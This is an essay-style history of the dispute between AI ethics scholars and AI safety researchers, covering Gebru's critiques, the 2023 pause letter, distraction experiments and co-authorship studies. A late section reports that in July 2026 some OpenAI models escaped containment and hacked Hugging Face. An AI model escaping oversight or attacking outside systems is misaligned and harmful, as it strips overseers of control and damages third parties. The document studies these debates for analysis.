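Wired published Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* on 30 November 2022, soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest funders. Gebru argued that billionaires who feared or hoped for a superhuman machine had funded companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the name of safety, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 then set off a race to build ever larger language models. In her view, money meant to make AI safe had sped up the development of harmful systems.

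One of Gebru's examples would fit easily into Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. OpenAI had restricted people from sharing realistic generated faces on social media. Start-ups such as StabilityAI called such measures "paternalistic", and OpenAI dropped the restriction. Dafoe would have called this value erosion. But Gebru wanted to name the people who had funded the race, while Dafoe was describing a pressure that could affect any developer.

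Her argument is weaker as an account of what would have happened without those donors. Google had its own language models and commercial reasons to use them, so some kind of race was likely anyway. The donors may have sped it up, but a list of their investments can't show by how much.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how to respond. One wanted a database of "misinformation" about the movement in large news outlets. Another advised against it, partly because careful people would not be fooled by "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". A third rejected Gebru's claim that rich investors had captured the movement, but thought the best way to disprove it was to work on the harms she had raised. The forum post *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors* called Gebru's dismissal from Google unfair and said effective altruists should give her and Mitchell as much support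 as possible.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", with governments stepping in if companies did not act quickly. The one-agent test points to this kind of remedy because such a pause would restrain every competitor at once.

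The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support, and the paper's authors objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, was one of those supporters. His foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

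On 31 March all four authors published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for their products' outputs.

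The reply also rejected the idea that the race was inevitable. It described the race as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", much as Stilgoe had written that Uber chose how to test its car. This is a structural argument in Young's sense, because it concerns who gains and who has the power to decide. It departs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe by treating the companies as free to behave differently. Yet both the reply and the letter called for governments to restrain the race between companies by regulating the whole industry. They differed mainly over what the race endangered and who should have a say in it. The letter opposed leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The reply agreed, but also opposed leaving them to academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money. It called for a say for people such as gig workers, artists, and content moderators traumatised by what they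 had to read.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it, but so did the heads of AI companies. That June, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had gone from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

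The structural perspective gives the executives a defence. In the earlier example of five firms, a chief executive could sincerely fear the race and still know that stopping alone would lower the risk very little. But an insincere executive would use the same defence. A better test of sincerity is how a company responds to a proposed rule that would bind it and all its competitors.

These texts contain complaints about money, ideology, expertise and attention. Critics often made them together, but evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others. For instance, a researcher with suspicious funding can still have a sound argument.

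### Money and ties to the laboratories

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the safety community recruits people and produces knowledge, looking at its web forums, careers advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Money was important to the community's growth. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for organisations, research and media projects that spread the community's ideas far beyond its members. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong".

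One account begins with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group and decides to work on risks from AI. The student then joins a technology company to build language models and reads papers from AI safety forums in the evenings. Someone on this career path can belong both to the movement that warns about AI and to a company that sells it.

A more recent example is Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. He now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is its chief executive, according to Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Ties like these are a good reason to have people without them check the research, as Brundage and colleagues proposed for companies' claims, even though the ties don't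 make the research wrong.

Fairness researchers had a similar problem, as the events at Google had shown. Both communities took money from technology companies or their investors, so either could have made this complaint about the other.

### Ideology and the "TESCREAL bundle"

In 2023 Gebru and the writer Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for the beliefs they saw behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. DAIR's *TESCREAL* expands the acronym as "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome present human limits, and extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are related visions of a technological future. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning, and their community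 overlaps with effective altruism.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym was a practical necessity because the same people kept appearing in several movements, and listing each person's links made the paper unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism, and his Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

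In the abstract of the paper, published in *First Monday* in 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it is so undefined. They also trace the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people who pursue AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that the resulting systems centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps their makers evade accountability.

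The argument about testing is independent of the history. An engineer can test a car's brakes because she knows what brakes are for, but no list of tests could cover a machine meant to do anything. Amodei and colleagues had much the same difficulty with their cleaning robot. A safety researcher could fully accept this part of the paper and conclude that nobody should build AGI yet.

The eugenics argument is harder to use against a particular claim. The history of an idea may help explain why people find it attractive and whom they tend to overlook, but it can't establish whether an advanced machine would escape control. A critic would also need evidence about today's developers to show that old prejudices affect today's systems.

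The acronym also groups together people who want opposite policies. In 2026, "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, opposed regulation, while many effective altruists put safety first. They disagreed sharply on this even if, as Torres has argued, their visions of the future are nearly identical. Gebru had described effective altruism in 2022 as an ideology of the powerful, but in September 2026 a US Defense Department post, quoted by Texas Public Radio, called for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

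### Who counts as an expert

Ahmed and colleagues call the safety community an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share values and methods of producing knowledge. They worry that members can strengthen one another's beliefs through forums, forecasts and prizes, and that policymakers in Europe and the United States then turn to them for solutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point more sympathetically, saying that these researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by working outside universities but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Less sympathetic critics told the Washington Post in 2023 that the community's claims sounded "closer to a religion than research", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

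Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only the safety community, so their work can't show that AI ethics is more open to outsiders or better at correcting its mistakes.

The definition of "safety" matters because it affects whom a government asks for advice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition on which AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find it appealing but say that it conflicts with the way safety researchers and organisations often talk. Someone who studies biased lending software is a safety researcher under the simple definition, but officials who follow the narrower usage may not think to invite anyone from FAccT to a meeting on "AI safety".

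Experts' views are also more mixed than the labels suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI. Another complained that people expect catastrophe from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". These are selected answers, so they don't show how common such views are.

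### Suspicion of AI ethics

Many people working on alignment were just as suspicious of AI ethics. Vox reported in 2022 that they saw much of the ethics work at leading laboratories as "glorified public relations" that let companies express concern and avoid embarrassment without changing the direction of AI development. Kasirzadeh made a similar criticism when she wrote about ethics washing, and so did some ethics researchers inside companies. In 2020 Whittaker joked that her AI ethics joke needed approval from PR, legal and "our partners in the Department of Defense".

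The events at Google support only part of this suspicion. They suggest that a company may tolerate ethics research until it threatens a product. But Gebru could probably have kept her job by providing good publicity, so it makes little sense to accuse her of doing public relations.

Safety researchers also complained that AI ethics scholars denied what the systems could do. The 2023 reply gave them some reason to think this, since it called powerful digital minds "imaginary". But its authors had a practical reason to resist exaggeration. They thought that people who imagine a mind behind the text will trust it too readily and may hold the machine responsible instead of its builders. That danger doesn't show how capable a system is, since a model may be able to break into a computer even if it understands nothing in the sense that interests a linguist.

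Some people on the safety side accepted part of the blame. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in August 2022 that some people working on long-term policy tended to "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. Vox suggested that the hostility was worse because public attention seemed limited, which led people to see projects they considered misguided as competitors too.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

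The distraction argument is that attention to future catastrophe takes attention and resources away from present harm, a claim that researchers can test. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made this argument, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that the distraction might happen because stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, though they don't necessarily describe the greatest risk.

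Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such stories make the public less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

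The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

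One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, this result narrowly missed the threshold. It also did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive.

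Participants thought existential risks would have about as much impact as immediate ones if they happened, which is also puzzling, because extinction would obviously be worse than biased software. Perhaps many did not take the scenario literally, or a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top to show the difference.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. They can't show what years of coverage would do or how funding would change. A participant can rate both kinds of risk as very serious, but money a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction in its review of the evidence, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

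Even a record of every grant would not show whether extinction research took money from fairness research. If a foundation gives $4 million to research on extinction, fairness research has lost that money only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it there. Bankman-Fried's fund supported longtermist causes, so without the fear of extinction, much of its money might have gone to causes other than fairness. But when a university has a fixed budget for "AI and society", each post it gives to one community is unavailable to the other.

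Swoboda and colleagues, including Prunkl and Uuk, examined the wider argument. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helping companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

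Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for any of these steps. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment and the fear. Executives were already powerful, and those in industries such as tobacco usually played risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues also argued that attention isn't always fixed, and that worry about one kind of risk can increase interest in another. They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, but accepted that some distraction was possible.

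This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that talk of extinction has crowded out everything else, but a more careful critic could make a much weaker claim. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, and they consider this normal for an international meeting on global problems. But a summit has limited hours and seats, so this emphasis may be the kind of displacement that critics had in mind. Newsom's veto shows that one governor was not distracted, but it doesn't show how much time California's legislators had spent on the bill.

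### After the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist in 2023. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reported that employees at several companies pressed for a pause. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed.

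There is little sign that these events changed the position of AI ethics scholars as a group. Texas Public Radio's guide still describes them as wanting society to focus on the harms AI is already causing, names Gebru as a notable voice, and reports that some of them call existential warnings a distraction. Its entry on the group quotes no scholar responding to the incidents or the calls for a slowdown, and mentions no one who had changed their mind. But a short guide is weak evidence about individuals, some of whom may have revised their view of what AI can do without changing their priorities.

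The incidents weaken one part of the 2023 reply, because loss of control is harder to dismiss as a fantasy after agents have broken into another company. But the rest of the reply applies to the attack rather well. It called for holding builders accountable for their products, and here a company had failed to contain its own system. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and Stilgoe had made the same point about Elaine Herzberg.

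Critics who distrusted the executives' signatures in 2023 could also point to the profit motive again. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public within a year, according to the Irish Times. The companies also worried that a joint pause might break competition law and that Chinese companies would overtake them. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but critics could find another reason for distrust in the political activity of its president, Greg Brockman. He had helped found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want AI regulation, according to Texas Public Radio.

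That suspicion is harder to apply to the employees. Coxon gave up his job to criticise his employer, and a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wanted to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, urged people who stayed at AI companies to consider how they could use their leverage. Gebru had tried to use hers at Google in 2020, when she made a more open review process a condition of staying. Google was able to let her go even though thousands of its employees and outside experts signed a letter in protest. Employees who want to slow down a laboratory may need legal protection for their criticism as much as they need colleagues who agree with them.

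## Joint research and how rare it is, 2020–2026

Some researchers worked across the divide between AI ethics and catastrophic risk while others argued about motives. David Krueger, who had objected to splitting AI risk into accidents and misuse, helped direct a paper on software that pursues goals with little human guidance. It appeared at FAccT in June 2023, less than three months after the pause letter. Safety researchers had studied such software for years, but the paper was written for fairness scholars.

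### Agents at a fairness conference

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, asked those scholars to prepare for AI systems that act more and more on their own. Most of the 22 authors were at Cambridge, including one at its existential-risk centre, or at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They didn't try to say which systems count as agents. Instead they named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

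- Underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

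A search engine scores low on most of these. Someone using one to write a literature review still has to type the queries, pick the papers and take notes. A more agentic system would take the topic and return a finished review, and the user would no longer choose what went into it.

The paper takes much of its idea of an agent from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and much of its list of harms from fairness research. The two traditions disagreed about whether to speak of a machine's agency at all. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the engineers who design a system and the exploited workers who label its data. Chan and colleagues shared these worries but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who assume software can't have agency won't notice when they give up their own to it. They also kept agency separate from responsibility.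 A company can be responsible for its software, just as an employer who hires carelessly can be liable for what an employee chooses to do.

This let them consider both blame and structural causes, as Krueger had wanted. They cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe to argue that economic incentives and company culture probably matter a lot when a system does harm, but they thought the developer was likely to be blameworthy too.

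Chan and colleagues' reasons for expecting more agentic systems were also mostly structural. A company whose software needs fewer people can work more cheaply than its rivals, and an army that adopts such a system may push other armies to follow. The researchers expected companies to overcome the remaining technical limits or ignore them "in the pressure to deploy". Critics might call this determinism and object that describing progress as inevitable excuses the people making it happen. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" made much the same complaint about the pause letter. Chan and colleagues answered the charge of determinism by saying that someone can campaign to ban a technology and still study how to limit the damage in case the campaign fails.

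They were especially worried about harms that build up slowly across a society. They mentioned evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Young's Sandy and Kasirzadeh's Mandy faced this kind of pressure. They also discussed social media software that learns to keep people engaged over long periods. If angry people watch more videos, a system that plans ahead can increase viewing by making them angry first. A safety researcher would call this a badly chosen objective, and a fairness scholar would ask who profits from the extra viewing.

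The paper anticipates these harms but doesn't measure them, so it can't show how serious they will be. The authors expected existing methods to produce noticeably more agentic systems, but did not claim that a dramatic leap was near. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 suggests that this forecast was, if anything, too cautious.

### Testing more than the model

In July 2023 Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published a short article in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, calling for a sociotechnical approach to safety. That October, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) cited the article in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* when describing a "sociotechnical gap", in which evaluators judged a system's safety from its technical parts, such as its training data, without considering the people and institutions around it.

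All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind. One of them, William Isaac, had helped assemble the Oakland crime data that Ensign and colleagues used in their model of police patrols. The group proposed testing AI systems at three layers, using misinformation as an example. The first is capability, which here means whether a system produces false statements. The second is human interaction, which here means whether people believe those statements. That may depend on who they are and how the product labels its output. The third is systemic impact. Widespread use might damage trust in the media, but that also depends on whether a society has reliable fact-checkers.

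Weidinger and colleagues took this approach partly from safety engineering. Engineers used to judge an industrial process by examining each component and adding up the results. That method fails when software and people interact freely, because the interactions can create dangers that no single part has. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described the railways of 1914 similarly.

Some harms are also too rare to see in an ordinary experiment. Suppose a chatbot leaves one user in 1,000 with a false belief about how to vote. A study of 500 people would have a 61% chance of finding nobody affected. Yet if 100 million people used the chatbot, it would mislead 100,000 of them.

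The group collected every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Few of these evaluations went beyond the first layer, and even well-studied harms had gaps in coverage. Of the 83 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping, 60 covered only text. Several tests of "discriminatory bias" covered binary gender or skin colour but left out traits such as age, religion and social class.

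Both communities can work within this framework. A safety researcher can test a model for dangerous capabilities while a sociologist studies how a hospital's staff come to rely on it. But testing doesn't change incentives. A company that found its chatbot was damaging public trust, and knew a rival would offer the same product, would be in much the same position as the careful firm in the earlier five-firm example. Weidinger and colleagues thought interactions between the layers were often still within developers' control. Two years later, Shah and colleagues, at the same company as Weidinger, set structural risks aside.

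### A grant programme, a report and an association

Public bodies began to use similar language. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, opened a grant programme for "systemic AI safety", meaning research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure where AI is used. The programme gave researchers who study public services or organisations a reason to apply to a safety body for funding, even if they did not consider themselves safety researchers.

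The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a larger example. Its contributors include Alondra Nelson and Deborah Raji, a prominent AI auditing researcher, and it has a section on bias. Roytburg and Miller complain that landmark reports like this one concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness, but that is too harsh on Bengio's report.

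The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes bias as a malfunction, alongside loss of control. The systemic risks include lost jobs, concentrated markets, environmental damage and threats to privacy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had likewise classed biased software as an accident. Fairness scholars took part in the report, but its classification of bias still doesn't match how those scholars usually explain it.

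The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both communities in its name, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention it as a recent attempt to create a hybrid community. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in its conference proceedings in July 2026, praised the association but pointed out that even its calls for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They wanted it to try joint tracks and doctoral workshops that required technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Such a rule could produce some token co-authors, but it would at least make people from the two communities read each other's drafts.

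### Who writes with whom

Two studies tried to measure how common such work is. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to help discard irrelevant papers, which left the 6,442 mentioned earlier. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

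Their keyword lists put some structural-risk terms under safety ("AI arms race", "race to the bottom") and others under ethics ("power asymmetry", "sociotechnical perspective"). Someone who wrote about both AI races and power, as Kilian did, would count as mixed even if they had never read anything from the other community.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. By their count, 83.1% of the links stay within one community. The share is 73.5% among links involving safety researchers and 68.2% among links involving ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the communities counts once in the total but lowers both communities' shares. For example, if safety researchers had 100 links with one another, there would be about 36 links between the communities and 77 among ethics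 researchers, so 177 of the 213 links, or 83%, would stay within a community.

The sum works only if every author belongs to one side or the other, but 51% of these authors count as mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author also can't have a joint paper in the data, because any paper they wrote together would match at least one keyword, and that keyword would make one of them mixed. The links across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to whichever side they leaned towards. If so, the 83.1% describes people who lean the same way, rather than people who are, in Roytburg and Miller's words, "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

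A more serious problem is that an author's label comes from the same papers that create the author's links. Two people who write all their papers together will always get the same label, whatever they write about. To test for chance, Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels among the authors and found significantly less clustering. But shuffling breaks the connection between a label and the papers that produced it, so the test can't measure how much of the clustering comes from the method itself. Running the same analysis on two neighbouring fields not known for feuding, such as computer vision and language processing, would have been more informative.

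They also measured how many steps separate two authors. If A has written with B, and B with C, then A is two steps from C. Five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were shuffled, which is a real but moderate gap. At seven steps, pairs from different communities are no longer significantly harder to connect than pairs from the same one.

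Ethics researchers are also far from one another. Only 15.0% of ethics pairs are within five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs. An ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random colleague in ethics. Part of the apparent gap between the two communities may come from loose connections within ethics, perhaps because its researchers come from so many disciplines.

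The study's most alarming claim is that the connection between the two communities depends on very few people, but this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular. Of the shortest chains between the communities, 88.1% run through the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people. (The abstract attributes these connections to 5% of papers, but the measurement counts authors.) When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. In any network where a few people have a great many co-authors, most short chains run through them.

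Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors in batches and reported that connections decayed much faster than in their random comparisons, but their figures don't support this. After they removed 200 authors, the share carried by the top 5% had fallen by 37 percentage points in the real network and by 39 points in the one with shuffled labels. The study is better evidence of a moderate gap than of a fragile connection.

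### Four ways to treat the other field

People can take up another community's ideas without writing with any of its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore examined the papers' contents, and in the latest version of their study they distinguish four modes of engagement:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other field. It can expose real disagreements, but it can also turn into personal attacks.
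- Disengagement means leaving the other field's positions alone. It saves researchers from divisive arguments but allows caricatures to survive.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means putting both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. It helps to build broad coalitions, but questions that fall between the fields can go unanswered.
- Critical bridging means addressing the disagreements directly while working together on shared problems.

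They classified each paper using two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A 3 or 4 counts as high. They left out 19 of their 3,555 papers because they couldn't obtain the full text.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
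|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a "deliberate refusal" to engage, but their scores can't detect a refusal, because any paper that doesn't discuss the other field gets a low score. The safety collection includes work on mislabelled data and on robots that must avoid dangerous movements, and researchers working on these problems had no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. It is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual without a similar count for other pairs of neighbouring fields.

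About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers mention the other field, mostly in passing. The wording of the two literatures has also become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more similar in recent years.

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. This fits the suspicion described earlier, but only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers have been confrontational since 2018. Most of the quarrel took place in open letters, magazines and online forums, which the study didn't cover.

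Researchers can still cooperate after one of them publishes a confrontational paper. One of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples is a 2022 FAccT paper which argued that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Its first author, Deborah Raji, later contributed to the International AI Safety Report.

### How reliable the scores are

Reading more than 3,500 papers would take two people a very long time, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, give each text the two scores and a short rationale. They told the model to look for discussion of the other field's positions. A shared topic or method was not enough, so an ethics paper about alignment could still get the lowest engagement score.

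The model initially put 172 papers in the three rarer modes. To check its classifications, the two authors scored all of these themselves, along with 100 randomly chosen disengaged papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two raters agree on 80% of papers and chance alone would give 60%, they are 20 points above chance out of a possible 40, so kappa is 0.5. Kappa was initially a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

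Where the scores differed, the authors read the model's rationale and changed their own score if they found it justified. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and the rarer modes ended up with 163 papers. A second look can correct real mistakes, but someone who has just read an argument for a score is no longer judging independently, so the initial values better measure how well the model and a human reader agree.

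The check was also too small to show whether the model missed many bridging papers. It covered only 100 of the roughly 3,360 papers that the model had first classed as disengaged. Even if all 100 were classed correctly, up to 3% of the rest could be misclassified at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be about 100 papers, compared with 59 in the bridging group. The true number of bridging papers could therefore be well above 59, although even 200 would be less than 6% of the total.

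### Where engaged papers meet

The papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, and 25% deal with reward modelling, in which a system learns from examples or feedback what people want. Each subject appears in only about 10% of disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers discuss the same methods but express doubt that anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target.

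The two fields hardly ever engage with each other on engineering. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. This is unfortunate because safeguards can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. A company could satisfy one set of critics with a change that worsens the problem another set cares about, and no one would notice without testing for both. Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that would require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups fairly, which would help with such conflicts.

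### Agreement about races

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to identify the risks and remedies discussed in each of the 163 papers in the three rarer modes. The model produced 94 codes and grouped them into 15 themes. One theme is that races turn safety into a collective-action problem. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to, as in the earlier example of five firms.

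The papers on this theme largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make credible and enforceable promises to cooperate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised much the same question in 2019, when they listed what an international norm would need.

Structural AI risk is the closest the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk literatures come to a shared explanation, but only about 14% to 16% of the papers in each mode discuss it (8 bridging, 5 confrontational and 10 or 11 coexistence papers). The more specific code, for competitive pressure that undermines safety, applies to only about ten papers. Concentration of power is somewhat more common, at about 25 papers.

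Confrontational papers discuss races about as often as bridging papers do, so hostility to the other field doesn't seem to stop people from accepting this explanation. The numbers are too small to say more than that, since with 5 papers out of 32, the true share could easily be half or twice as large. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also checked the model's scores against independent human judgment, but not its coding of themes.

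The theme analysis also leaves out the 3,373 disengaged papers, some of which may be about races too. One author had earlier sorted the whole collection by hand, using titles and abstracts. In that count, 114 papers fell under "accumulative systemic risks", a category from the safety list, and 75 under corporate capture of regulation, a category from the ethics list. Both numbers are larger than the total for bridging. Researchers evidently study structural causes much more often than they discuss the other field's work on them.

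Of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, 13 discuss how to give public overseers the knowledge and authority they need. Only 1 of the 21 bridging ethics papers does, compared with 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. Ethics scholars who engage with safety research and want stronger oversight therefore tend to ask for it in papers that reject the safety community's framing, even though some safety researchers are asking for much the same thing.

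Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest combining work on oversight with work on races. In the five-firm example, the rule for every firm would need an inspector who could see each firm's tests and stop a release. Safety researchers have tried to work out how such a rule could hold between rivals, and ethics researchers have long studied what happens when a company can choose its own auditor or ignore the findings.

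## Catastrophe without a rogue system, 2021–2026

In the five-firm example, the disaster begins with one badly tested system. Since 2021, several catastrophic-risk researchers have described disasters that could happen even if every system passed its tests and did roughly what its owner asked. In these accounts, people lose control through competition, dependence or the concentration of power. That focus makes this work closer to social criticism than any other work in the field.

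### Companies that no longer need people

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which includes several short stories about human extinction in which no single person or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" here means many powerful actors exist at once.

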